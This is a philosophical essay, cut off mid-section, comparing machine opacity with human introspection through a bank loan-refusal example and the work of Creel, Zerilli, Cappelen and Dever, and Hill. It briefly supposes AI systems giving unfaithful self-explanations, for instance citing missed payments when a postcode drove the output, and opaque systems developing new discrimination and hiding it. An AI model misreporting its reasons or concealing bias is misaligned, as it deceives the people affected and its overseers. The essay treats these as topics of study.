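# Machine transparency and human introspection: can users see into machine cognition as people see into their own minds?

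## What transparency means for a mind and for a machine

People usually think they know what they believe, what they intend and why they have just done something, and they now ask for similar knowledge of machines. Programs that learn from data help make decisions about credit, hiring, medical care and parole, and lawmakers, engineers and philosophers have called for these programs to be transparent, often without saying clearly what they mean. The European Commission's expert group on AI named transparency as one of seven key requirements in its 2019 guidelines but, as Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency*, did not define it further. Philosophers of mind have used the same word since the early twentieth century, with different meanings from the engineers', to describe how people relate to their own experiences and, later, their own beliefs.

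Suppose a man applies to two banks for the same loan, with the same papers. At one bank, a loan officer reads the file and refuses. At the other, a clerk feeds the file to a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and the output is a refusal. The applicant asks both banks why. The officer replies that the applicant missed two payments last year and has an irregular income. The model, given the same question, produces nearly the same sentence. The applicant is a user of both in a broad sense, because he has to live with the decision and cannot inspect the system that produced it as a developer could. He may want to know how each decision came about, whether the stated reason was the one that mattered, or only what he should do differently next time. People have used the word "transparency" for all of these.

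### What the network computes

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* introduces neural networks through the perceptron, a 1958 design. A perceptron takes inputs of 0 or 1, multiplies each input by a number assigned to it, and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

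A bank could in principle run its lending on one such unit. The inputs might be whether an applicant has a steady income, has missed a payment in the past year and has lived at the same address for three years, with multipliers of 2, −3 and 1 and a threshold of 0. If all three are true, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the sum would have been 3 and the bank would have lent. Anyone who can do this addition can see why the application failed and what would have changed the outcome.

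The multipliers are the network's weights. In a real network, a training procedure adjusts them in small steps over many examples until the outputs fit. Zednik stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that engineers design the learning procedure and select the data but are mostly ignorant of which weight ended up with which value, and why. He considers this ignorance part of the method's success, since it lets the network reach solutions that no engineer would have thought of.

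Language models contain billions of weights arranged in layers. The program cuts the text of the application into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these lists from the ones below it and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at "payments" can depend on the preceding word, "missed". These temporary numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the network turns them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one, often by a weighted random draw. It adds that token to the text and runs the layers again. Each pass produces one token, so a 200-word refusal letter takes about 270 passes. Many current models also write out reasoning before the answer, called the chain of thought, which they generate in the same way.

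Whoever runs the model can record the whole process, including the weights, the input, every activation, the probabilities at each step and the outcome of each random draw. An engineer can reproduce the refusal by using the same weights, input and draws, though rounding on parallel hardware may introduce small differences. The applicant can keep only the text he sent and the text he received. No instrument recorded the officer's neurons while she read the file, and she cannot read it for the first time again.

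### What introspection reaches

Most people think the officer has a source of information about her decision that the applicant lacks. This source is introspection, a way of learning about one's own mental states that is not open to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, last updated 2024) sets minimal conditions for it. The resulting judgment must be about one's own mind, not other minds or the outside world, and about what is happening there now or happened a moment ago. If the officer notices her own frown in the window and concludes that the file annoys her, she has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have done the same. If the applicant telephones a month later, she answers from memory and her notes. That may still be self-knowledge, which broadly means knowing one's own mental states by any route, but it is no longer introspection. Many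 philosophers also require introspection to be direct, to detect a state that already existed, and to take some effort, though others dispute each of these requirements.

The usual candidates for introspection are attitudes and conscious experiences. The officer's attitudes include her belief that the man will default, her intention to refuse, and her wish to be done by five. Her conscious experiences include the look of the form on her desk and a feeling of unease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no major philosopher today holds that people can introspect the whole mind. They cannot introspect early visual processing or the detection of speech sounds, for example. The officer sees words on a page and hears a sentence on the telephone, but she cannot introspect how her brain got from light and air pressure to either. Most philosophers would say that she cannot directly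 introspect her character traits either. The applicant asked about the causes of her decision, and whether she can introspect those is contested and largely an empirical question.

Philosophers also disagree about how self-knowledge works when it succeeds. The inner-sense account holds that the mind scans its own states much as the senses scan the world. This view goes back to John Locke, and David Armstrong revived it in the 1960s. Inferential accounts hold that people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's, from behaviour, circumstances and a rough theory of what makes people act. Gareth Evans proposed that we find out what we believe by considering the world rather than ourselves. Richard Moran argues that someone who states a belief is normally making up her mind about the matter, and that she speaks with authority because the commitment is hers. People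 may well use several of these methods, and the encyclopedia's entry describes as implausible the idea that any one covers every case.

### Seeing into a system

The applicant wants insight into how both banks reached their decisions, much as a journalist wants insight into a parliamentary committee's decisions when she asks it to be more transparent. Andrada and colleagues call this reflective transparency. A system has it to the extent that people can see into its workings and effects and so deliberate about them. Andrada and colleagues divide it into types according to what people can see.

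Information transparency means disclosing facts about the system, such as its algorithm or training data, so that others can judge whether it is fair, safe or lawful. The facts needed depend on who is judging. A regulator looking for discrimination may need the training data, while the applicant may need only the factors that counted against him. The corresponding facts for the loan officer would be the lending manual, her training and the record of her past decisions.

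Software has a material side that is easy to forget, including hardware, energy, mining and labour. A company can be open about its algorithm without disclosing how much electricity it uses. Andrada and colleagues mention an estimate, reported in 2019, that training some AI systems can emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. The officer's decision has a material side too, including her pay, her bonus and the number of files she has to clear in a day. The applicant couldn't learn from any of this how his own case was decided, though a quota of forty files a day might make him wonder how carefully she read his.

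Transformational transparency concerns how using a system changes the people who use it. Satellite navigation, for example, can alter drivers' ability to find their way unaided without their noticing. A bank clerk who has passed files to a model for three years may have lost the ability to judge them, and inspecting the model's weights would not reveal this.

On this account, transparency is a relation between a system and a person or group, and it comes in degrees. Andrada and colleagues also distinguish transparency in principle from transparency in practice. A trained network might be completely explainable in principle, even if only by a mind superior to a human one, while in practice nobody can say what a given set of its weights means. They hold that transparency in practice is what matters for the ethics of these systems.

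### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, a philosopher of science, sets aside two common sources of opacity, company secrecy and outsiders' ignorance, and asks what about a program remains opaque to a skilled person with full access. The applicant faces all three problems. In answer, Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because their programmers keep adding modules and join them with local fixes that have no theoretical motive, so a model that appears to follow a tidy procedure computes something else. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Astronomers working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same correlation function model with two standard software packages, compared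 the results and found coding errors that their field hadn't known about. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, a fault that can't be found by reading the program.

Creel's main claim about the three is that each can occur without the others. This counts against an earlier view, which she attributes to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that someone who can break a process into acceptable steps will thereby understand the algorithm. She replies that a computer program always breaks into steps, and a person may follow every one without seeing how they produce the result together.

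Creel relates her forms of transparency to David Marr's work on vision. Marr held that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries them out. Creel compares functional transparency to the level of the algorithm and run transparency to the level of hardware. She does not match structural transparency to any of Marr's levels, or any form of transparency to his top level. Yet an applicant may well have a question at that top level, because it matters to him whether the bank's model estimates his chance of default or the profit the bank could expect from him.

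In the perceptron with three weights, following the run is almost the same as knowing the rule. As networks grow, following the run reveals less about the rule. Creel grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, but she denies that this would show why the network classified the input as it did or how much each unit contributed. The engineers know the algorithm that guided the learning but not the procedure that the network learned, so they lack functional transparency in the sense that matters to the applicant.

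Size alone makes the tracing impractical. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton has proposed that a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the weights in reasonable time. A modest language model with seven billion weights uses each one roughly once per token. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 220 years per token, and every token of the application has to be processed before the first token of the refusal letter can appear. Creel also objects to such tests because a person who has traced one path knows only that path, which may have been unusually simple, such as one where the input leads straight to an error message.

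Run transparency also covers the data. Creel's example is the risk scores that American courts use in sentencing. The scores draw on earlier arrests, and where the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the bias enters with the input and cannot be seen in the algorithm or the code. A bank's old lending records could bias a loan model in the same way. A record of the run is also useful if a language model picks tokens by a random draw, because the same file might have led to an approval on another run. Only the recorded probabilities, or many repeated runs, would show how close the applicant came to approval.

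Creel's questions about computers also make sense for the officer. The officer follows some lending policy, which may or may not be the one in the manual. Her brain carries out that policy in some way. And something particular happened in her brain on the afternoon she read this file, perhaps after sleeping badly.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Most later writers on opacity start from Humphreys's 2009 definition, which Greif quotes in full in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. Stated slightly more formally, a process P is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if P has at least one epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

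The definition refers to a person and a time, so calling a model opaque is incomplete without saying to whom and when. On Monday the model's refusal is opaque to the applicant, who has only the letter. The bank's engineer, who has the logs, knows many more of the elements. On Thursday the bank sends the applicant a list of the factors that counted against him, so he now knows more of the elements than he did on Monday, although the model has not changed. The definition also applies to human decisions, so the officer's own decision is opaque to her if she is unaware of some relevant step in it.

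Taken literally, the definition is also very strict, because a single unknown element is enough to make something opaque. By that standard, almost everything is opaque to almost everyone. Much therefore depends on which elements count as relevant, which Humphreys left open. Zednik proposes that an element is relevant to someone who can cite it to explain another element or the output as a whole, so different people need to know different elements. Knowing every weight and activation is then neither necessary nor, in most cases, sufficient for transparency. Engineers typically have those numbers already, but they are often the first to ask for a more informative explanation.

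Zednik's own example is a system that assesses loan risk. The teller who enters the data has to know that the date of birth goes in with the year first. The back-office employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a rather high risk. The applicant, whom Zednik calls the decision-subject, needs to know which factors contributed to the decision, since without them he cannot use any right to an explanation that European data protection law gives him. The example also includes the earlier borrowers whose records trained the system, the developers, and the examiners who check that it complies with the law. An explanation that suits the developer may not help the applicant.

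Greif adds that a model can be opaque in two ways. People may not know how it works inside, or they may not know what its elements stand for in the world. An engineer might find the internal pattern that tips the output towards refusal and still not know whether it tracks irregular pay, a certain kind of job, or a way of writing that happened to go with bad debts in the training data. Greif also takes "essentially opaque" to describe the real limits of a given kind of knower in given circumstances, not a property the process would have whoever looked at it.

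The applicant asked for the reason behind the decision, not for every relevant element. We can call what would satisfy him explanatory transparency, a label that covers demands with many names in the literature. A decision has explanatory transparency for a person when a true account of why it occurred is available, in reasons or causes that person can follow. A printout of activations would not meet this standard because the applicant couldn't follow it, and a clear letter would not meet it if the explanation it gave were false.

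Reasons differ from causes. Zednik notes that one can explain the same event causally, mathematically or rationally: the eight-ball moved because the cue ball struck it, because its motion vector is a certain function of the other ball's, or because Johnny wanted to win. In the loan case, two missed payments are a reason to refuse because they count in favour of refusing, but they are a cause only if they helped bring the refusal about. Suppose the officer refused because she disliked the man's accent, and thought of the payments only when he asked for an explanation. Her reply then cites a reason that any bank would accept but gives a false account of why she refused. If she is sincere, psychologists call the reply a confabulation. The model's reply can go wrong in the same way if it cites the payments when the computation depended on the postcode. AI researchers use the term "faithfulness"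 for the match between an explanation and the process it is meant to explain.

### Seeing through

The philosophy of tools uses "transparency" in a different sense. A practised carpenter attends to the nail, not the hammer, so writers in the tradition of Martin Heidegger call the hammer transparent. Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use, meaning that the user stops noticing the tool and sees through it to the task. It depends on skill. If a device displays information, the user must learn both to read the display easily and to operate the device fluently. After a thousand files, the clerk at the second bank can do both. He pastes in the papers, reads the output and thinks about the applicant without thinking about the software.

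None of this implies that he knows how it works. Michael Wheeler, whom Andrada and colleagues quote, observed that a device can have either kind of transparency without the other. A person may understand precisely how a device works while it is broken, when its failure makes it hard to ignore. A device may also run so smoothly that nobody notices it, even though nobody can understand its inner workings. How far the two kinds compete in practice is a question for studies of users. The officer is not a tool, so the notion applies to her as a user of tools such as her spreadsheet and reading glasses, which are transparent to her.

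Transparency of belief, an idea from Evans, means that a person answers a question about his own mind by answering one about the world. Asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the same facts as he would if asked whether there will be one. When the applicant asks the officer whether she really believes he will default, she opens the file rather than searching herself for a belief. Alex Byrne has put the method as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Following it leads to a true conclusion even when p is false. If the officer misreads the file and wrongly concludes that the man will default, she does believe it, so her statement about her belief is correct. She does not learn from this method how she came to believe it.

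The clerk can ask the language model the same question, and the network will compute its answer from the same file. The procedure looks similar, but this does not settle whether the network contains anything that deserves to be called a belief and that the answer could report.

Phenomenal transparency, finally, is a feature of experience. *Dretske on transparency* (Metzinger, 2019) defines a conscious state as transparent if introspection gives access only to its content, meaning what it presents, and not to the properties of whatever carries that content. G. E. Moore remarked in 1903 that when we try to attend to the sensation of blue, we look through it and find only the blue. Gilbert Harman made the point in 1990 with the example of someone looking at a tree, who tries to attend to her visual experience and finds only more features of the tree. Similarly, the officer sees a red stamp on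 a form but does not notice that she is having a representation of a stamp, or notice the activity in her visual cortex that produced it.

Metzinger calls other conscious states opaque, such as our deliberate thoughts, which we experience as things that we construct and that could be false. A state can also change from one kind to the other. He describes someone who seems simply to perceive that a partner is unfaithful, then begins to suspect that the perception comes from an old jealousy. The officer might similarly see that the applicant is dishonest, then remember that a man with the same manner once defrauded her. She would then experience the applicant's dishonesty as her own suspicion rather than as a fact about the applicant.

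*Seeing through Transparency* (Bordini, 2022) sorts versions of the doctrine by strength. The strongest holds that introspection reveals only what the experience is of. Weaker versions hold that we can attend to the experience itself, but only together with its objects, or only with difficulty. Opponents of the strongest version point to afterimages, blurred vision and the specks of light that appear when people press on their eyes, all of which seem to belong to the experience and not to the world. An early criticism of Metzinger's own concept, *What is transparency?* (2005), raises the suspicion that the concept conflates several notions, since a person can be sensitive to earlier steps of processing, for instance by sensing that a perception is incomplete, without taking the perception to be a model.

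Metzinger says that phenomenal transparency is not a property of technical systems. He holds that even in the brain, unconscious representations are neither transparent nor opaque in this sense. The term therefore applies to the language model only if the model has experiences.

### Where the meanings cross

The officer's visual system and the model both use a long chain of processing to produce something usable, such as the sight of a red stamp or a word on a screen. The officer cannot introspect her visual cortex, and the applicant cannot see the model's activations. Philosophers of mind call her perception transparent because this processing is hidden, and engineers call the model opaque for the same reason. Metzinger (2005) writes in *Précis*, "Transparency is a special form of darkness." He explains that a conscious representation is transparent because earlier stages of processing are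 unavailable to introspection. A transparent machine, by contrast, would be one whose earlier stages are available.

Both senses of "transparent" come from glass. Something can be transparent because we don't notice it, like a window pane, or because we can see how it works, like a watch with a glass back. The two senses are confused even within computing. Andrada and colleagues cite Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi, who observe that computer scientists tend to call a process transparent when it is invisible to the user. Metzinger's example is e-mail. The network breaks a message into pieces, sends them by different routes and reassembles them without the recipient noticing. An engineer who promises a bank "transparent" software may therefore mean either that users won't notice its workings or that they can inspect them.

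Philosophers also use "transparency" to mean self-intimation, or epistemic transparency. In this sense, a mind is transparent to itself if it cannot be in a state without knowing it, or cannot be wrong about its own states. Metzinger thinks clinical evidence has refuted the idea that human minds are like this. People with Anton's syndrome, who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, deny that they are blind and describe what they claim to see.

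When someone says that people are transparent to themselves while machines are opaque, they may mean that the officer can say what she believes by thinking about the applicant, that she experiences a world rather than her own processing, that she cannot be mistaken about her own mind, or that she knows how her decision came about. The applicant's question is about the last of these, and the first three could all be true without answering it.

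| Sense of "transparent" | What comes into view | What may stay out of view | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information (reflective) | Facts about the system, such as its algorithm and training data | Whatever the owner does not disclose or does not know | Those who receive the disclosure and can judge it |
| Material (reflective) | Hardware, energy, labour, supply | How the system reaches a decision | Regulators, the public, users |
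| Transformational (reflective) | Changes in the user's own abilities | How the system reaches a decision | Users, and those who study them |
| Functional | The algorithm from input to output | How the code realises it; what happened in one case | Skilled people with access |
| Structural | How the code realises the algorithm | What happened in one case | Skilled people with access |
| Run | One execution, with its data and hardware | The general rule | Whoever holds the record and can read it |
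| Explanatory | A true account of why an output occurred | Every detail the account can do without | The person who asks |
| In use | The task | The tool | The practised user |
| Of belief | The facts the belief is about and, through them, the belief | How the belief arose | The believer |
| Phenomenal | The world as experienced | The processing behind the experience | The one who has the experience |

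## The view that human and machine decisions are equally opaque

Many people would say that the applicant got a better answer from the loan officer than from the model, because she knows why she refused him. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that she has much of an advantage. They suspect that people ask too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Set out in steps, their argument runs like this:

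1. Human decision-makers do not know, and cannot report, much of the processing that leads to their decisions.
2. The reasons they give are still good enough for most practical purposes, including official ones.
3. Machines can give reasons of the same grade, or engineers can make them do so.
4. The transparency we demand should depend on what is at stake in a decision, and not on whether a human or a machine makes it, unless something special justifies a difference.
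5. So it is a double standard to demand a view of a machine's inner workings while asking humans only for their reasons.

Steps 1 and 3 describe people and machines, while steps 2 and 4 concern what we should accept from them. Someone may agree the officer and the model are equally opaque and still hold the model to a higher standard, perhaps because its mistakes are stranger. Someone else may think the officer understands her own decisions quite well and want the model to meet the same standard.

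Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to have algorithmic decisions explained, but they object to rules that require inspecting a machine's inner workings. One of their examples is a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which held that an AI system should not substantially affect anyone's life unless it can generate a full explanation of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers in those fields cannot meet such a requirement either, and that it would keep new systems out of the fields with the most to gain from them.

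Their evidence about people is of mixed quality. On lending, they quote a remark from a magazine article rather than a measurement. The writer claims that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the credit checker likes the applicant, so that a well-groomed young person does better than an unshaven one. A review of research on courts gives them firmer support. It found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, although most try hard to be impartial. They also point out that a judge may state how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing without being able to say how she arrived at those weights.

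People know little about what happens in their own brains, but the reasons they give for their decisions can still be true. The officer doesn't know how her neurons produced her decision, and she may still be right that it was based on the missed payments. Step 1 matters for the argument only if people are often wrong about which considerations moved them, and finding out how often requires experiments on self-report.

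### Explaining without opening the head

Zerilli and colleagues take their account of a good enough reason from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what a thing does. From the physical stance, we use physics and chemistry. From the design stance, we rely on what the parts are for, as a child can work a video recorder without knowing anything about its circuits. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires.

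In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) discusses Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move by calculating the flow of electrons or by reading millions of lines of code. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. Of perhaps twenty or thirty legal moves, it will probably choose one of the best four. The same assumption can explain a move afterwards, for example that the computer moved its knight because that was the strongest move available.

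We automatically explain the officer's decision by her beliefs and desires. She believed that the man had missed two payments and that such people often default, and she wanted to avoid bad loans. This explanation doesn't mention neurons, but it lets us predict that she will refuse a similar applicant tomorrow. Zerilli and colleagues use research on everyday explanation to show why it satisfies us. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect to hear only the important factors, and ask as part of a conversation. A complete record of the officer's brain activity would meet none of these needs. Zerilli and colleagues take no position on whether beliefs and desires exist as separate items in the brain, since the explanations are useful either way.

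A machine could offer something similar. Zerilli and colleagues borrow four styles of explanation from a 2018 study by Binns and others, who illustrated them with car insurance. In the loan case, the bank could tell the applicant how much each factor counted for or against him, how often people like him succeed, which earlier customer with a similar file had the same outcome, or what would have to change for the bank to approve him. In the insurance example, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than a tenth of her driving had been at night. Software can often work out such answers by sending the system altered inputs and comparing the outputs, without anyone having to interpret the system's weights.

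In his later paper, Zerilli proposes two tests for these explanations. They should be brief enough to understand and let someone predict the system's outputs much better than chance. His example is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. "There was snow, so it must be a wolf" is short, lets someone predict what the network will do, and shows that the classification was unjustified. Zerilli asks only that such explanations predict no worse than the ones people give. He concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully the reasons people give reflect their motives, which makes it hard to say where his threshold lies.

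An explanation can also pass both tests and be false. Suppose a hundred people apply for loans, fifty from east of the river and fifty from west of it, and the bank's model refuses everyone from the east and approves everyone from the west. Forty-five of the easterners have missed a payment, and so have five of the westerners. The explanation "the model refuses people who have missed payments" then correctly predicts ninety of the hundred decisions. An applicant from the east who believes it may spend a year repairing his record, and the model will still refuse him. The explanation was brief and predictive, but it did not give him explanatory transparency because it was false.

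Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model used only criminal history and age, which correlate with race. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reveals a real pattern in the scores. A defender of parity has a better answer for the applicant from the east. The bank can change the payment record in his file without changing the address, and see that the output stays the same. This exposes the false explanation from outside the model, although the bank will only test changes that somebody thinks of.

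Language models raise a further difficulty because they write their own explanations. Zerilli was writing about networks that learn to classify from labelled examples, which he assumed were too simple to have deceptive motives. A separate procedure tests these networks to explain their decisions. When the clerk asks the language model for its reasons, nothing in the exchange tests whether its explanation would predict its next decision.

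### Unnecessary or irrelevant?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, reach a similar position from the philosophy of language. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and roughly 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation on her own data. She points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it shows about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. After watching the whole calculation, Lucie still doesn't know whether the bank refused her because of her income, some late card payments in her twenties or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

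Near the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever point out that people have explained and justified their decisions for a very long time without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads. They conclude that we can explain what a system does without knowing its internal computational structure. They add that it is "exceedingly tempting" to go further and call such knowledge irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, researchers who study the insides of networks to explain their decisions are making a mistake.

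People can explain decisions without such knowledge, but it doesn't follow that the knowledge is irrelevant. Sailors forecast storms for centuries without barometers, and a barometer still helps. Human explanations also depend on conditions that a network doesn't meet. When the officer says that the missed payments worried her, the applicant can make sense of this because he has the same kind of brain, has had debts of his own and has dealt with people all his life. Cappelen and Dever themselves insist that little of this carries over to machines, which they compare to aliens that we have built.

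In one of their own examples, a network learns from two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without, until a light blinks for the pile with stop signs. We can infer only that the network responds to some property, S, that most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack. S may be too complicated for any human to grasp. A few bits of coloured tape, or a layer of pixels too faint to see, can make the network give the wrong answer, so S is not the same as being a stop sign. Two networks that learn from the same photographs may even respond to very different properties.

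Cappelen and Dever use this example against people who treat a network's output as reliable evidence without asking what it means. The example also counts against the claim that the network's internals are irrelevant. "The model refused him because of the missed payments" is true only if the model responds to missed payments, and not to something else, S, that usually goes with them. Testing how the model's outputs change with its inputs will reveal some of these differences. Where it doesn't, evidence about what happened inside the network may help to decide between two explanations that have fitted every case so far.

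They could answer that the numbers inside a network don't determine what its states mean. On their theory, "550" is about Lucie's credit because of how SmartCredit learned and how banks use it, much as a word gets its meaning from its history and not from the speaker's brain. If so, nobody could tell what 13,483 means by examining the network alone. But Lucie also wants to know which items in her file made the difference, which is partly a question about causes inside the network, so her explanation may need facts about those causes as well as about SmartCredit's history and use.

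We sometimes have to examine the brain to explain human decisions too. Suppose a loan officer has a small stroke and stops noticing the left half of each page. She begins to refuse applicants whose income is printed there, and she sincerely says that they stated no income. That is her real reason, and it partly explains her refusals, but the bank needs a neurologist to find out what has gone wrong.

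### Is the opacity equal?

One objection to the argument is that people are better at giving reasons than Zerilli and colleagues think. In Strahovnik and Miklavčič's essay collection *Beyond Algorithms* (2025), the philosopher Vojko Strahovnik accepts that humans and machines should meet the same standard but denies that the human standard is as low as they suggest. He contrasts two accounts of judgement. In the rationalist account, a person reasons her way to a conclusion and can then state her reasons. In the social intuitionist account, which he takes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the judgement comes first, from intuition or feeling, and the person makes up her reasons afterwards. If people made most decisions this way, the standard for machines would be low.

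Strahovnik thinks that many of our reasons affect a judgement from the background without entering consciousness. The officer may not think about the recent closure of a local factory as she reads the file, but knowing about it makes an irregular income look worse to her. When asked whether she would have lent to the same man two years ago, she says yes and mentions the factory. On Strahovnik's account, she is now stating a reason that did affect her decision, not confabulating one. Her decision is still only partly transparent, because she won't be able to recover every such reason.

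Strahovnik draws a stricter conclusion about machines than Zerilli and colleagues do. If an analyst feeds invented files to the bank's network and fits simple rules to the outputs, Strahovnik considers those rules a fabrication after the fact. He would prefer to trace which units near the output triggered one another. But his essay doesn't refute the pessimistic view, because it gives no figures on how often people correctly identify the reasons for their decisions. Tracing the last few units will help only if they stand for something a person can recognise, and Lucie's bank could not promise her that they did.

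In another essay in Strahovnik and Miklavčič's collection, Martin Justin argues that machines are opaque in a different way from people. A person who completes "The glass stands on..." with "table" knows what a glass is and that it needs a flat surface. A language model will produce the same word, but according to Justin we don't know which patterns it has picked up or what information about the words those patterns carry.

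Zerilli and colleagues could object that Justin describes the person from the intentional stance and the model from the design stance. Nobody can say in detail how a brain stores its knowledge of glasses either. But this reply shows only that the two are equally opaque at the level of mechanism. Everyone has long practice in working out what other people know from what they say and do, but whether the same method works on a new kind of network is a guess that needs checking.

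### Should the standard be equal?

Even if the officer and the model are equally opaque, it is still an open question whether we should require the same of both. Several objections address only this question.

Zerilli and colleagues compare a decision about parole to a decision about where to eat because both involve practical reasoning. Justin doubts that the two are much alike, since a parole decision affects someone's basic rights and seems to call for a more detailed explanation. Zerilli and colleagues can agree, because they want regular independent reviews and published reasons wherever the stakes are high, for parole boards as well as machines. They give the same answer to the worry that one algorithm may affect millions of people, since a supreme court's decisions do too.

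The claim that human reasons are good enough is less secure. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and others, in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even "because I have to make copies". They use it to show that committees may accept bad justifications. But the study also weakens their step 2, because if people will accept an empty reason, their accepting the officer's reasons doesn't show that those reasons are adequate. A defender of parity could ask more of both banks, which would keep the standard equal but give up the idea that machines need only match what people now provide.

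Some critics defend a higher standard for machines by pointing to malfunctions. If the teller in Zednik's loan system enters a date of birth with the day first instead of the year, the system may treat a man of forty as ninety. From the intentional stance, we could say the system refused him because it believed he was too old. That explanation gives him grounds for a complaint, but somebody has to know how the system reads dates to find and repair the fault.

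Zerilli accepts that preventing and repairing malfunctions takes knowledge at the level of design, but he treats this as a separate goal from judging whether a decision was justified. The two are hard for a user to separate, because the applicant often can't tell whether he was refused because of a judgement or a fault. Still, the example of the officer with the stroke shows that when people break down, we look inside them if we can, just as we do with machines.

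Zerilli also allows for cases in which we know the reason for a system's decision but not how to interpret it. For example, a medical system may find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover more often than others. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, and a hospital that concluded that asthma was protective could do great harm. A fuller explanation has to include facts about the hospital as well as the system, so inspecting the network would not be enough.

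Another difference is that people have a right to privacy. Many of us would object if the bank could scan the officer's brain while she read each file, but nobody objects for the network's sake when an engineer records its activations. We may therefore ask to see more of a machine because looking does it no wrong. A stricter rule for the model isn't unfair to the model, although the term "double standard" suggests unfair treatment. If anyone loses, it is the people who would have benefited from a more accurate system that the rule keeps out of use.

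Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that machines are at least as transparent as people, but denies that a level of transparency good enough for humans is therefore good enough for machines. He argues that the hidden part of human decision-making is fairly safe because it evolved slowly, in similar environments, and is much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no human would make. His extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips, which some writers on AI have taken seriously as an illustration of the danger. He also gives the more ordinary example of racial discrimination, saying that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an opaque system may develop new ways of being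 racist and of hiding it.

Hill denies that this is prejudice against machines. He would not trust new kinds of humans with our decisions either if their minds varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do. If there were a single, slowly changing kind of AI that we had observed for a long time, the difference might disappear. His disagreement with Zerilli and colleagues is therefore smaller than it appears. They say that standards should be higher when the stakes are higher, and greater danger raises the stakes. They also accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators might then want to get the best possible performance from them. On Hill's argument, the standard should also depend on how well we can anticipate a decision-maker's errors.

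He does not measure how uniform human deciders are. Two officers at the same bank may treat the same file differently, whereas one model handles every file at the other bank. That model may be more consistent than the officers and still repeat a mistake that none of them would make. The bank could also guard against such mistakes without looking inside the model, by testing it on many files before using it. Hill's objection is strongest where the dangerous cases are rare or unlike anything the testers would think to try.

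Other philosophers base the demand for explanation on what a decision-maker owes to the person concerned. The bank should give the applicant due consideration, which means weighing the relevant facts about him and ignoring the irrelevant ones. The officer can do this without knowing how her brain works, if she reads the file properly. A clerk who passes on the model's output cannot tell whether the applicant's case received this consideration. If the bank doesn't know either, it may have wronged him even if the refusal was correct.

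This objection would hold even if people were proved to be just as opaque as machines, but it applies to people as well. An officer who refuses a man on sight because he is unshaven has also failed to consider him, whatever she writes in the letter. Due consideration does not obviously require the bank to understand every activation. But the bank has to know which facts counted, and it cannot learn that from an explanation that only predicts the refusals.

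When the officer gives her reason, she also commits herself to treating missed payments as a reason, whereas the model's list of factors creates no such commitment unless the bank decides to stand by it. If she says that she refused the man because of two missed payments and lends to someone with the same record tomorrow, a colleague can ask her to justify the difference.

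## The view that knowing one's own mind is not inspection

A colleague who asks the officer to justify the difference treats her as responsible for her opinion of the applicant, not as the person best placed to observe it. Those who call people and machines equally opaque tend to assume that self-knowledge means observing an inner mechanism, and then point out how little of it people can observe. The philosophers Gareth Evans, Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle deny, in different ways, that people normally learn what they believe or intend by observing a mechanism. If they are right, an engineer could see everything inside a machine and still lack the kind of knowledge people have of their own minds.

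### Making up one's mind

On Evans's account, the officer reopens the man's file to find out whether she believes he will default. Her eyes are, in Evans's words, "so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

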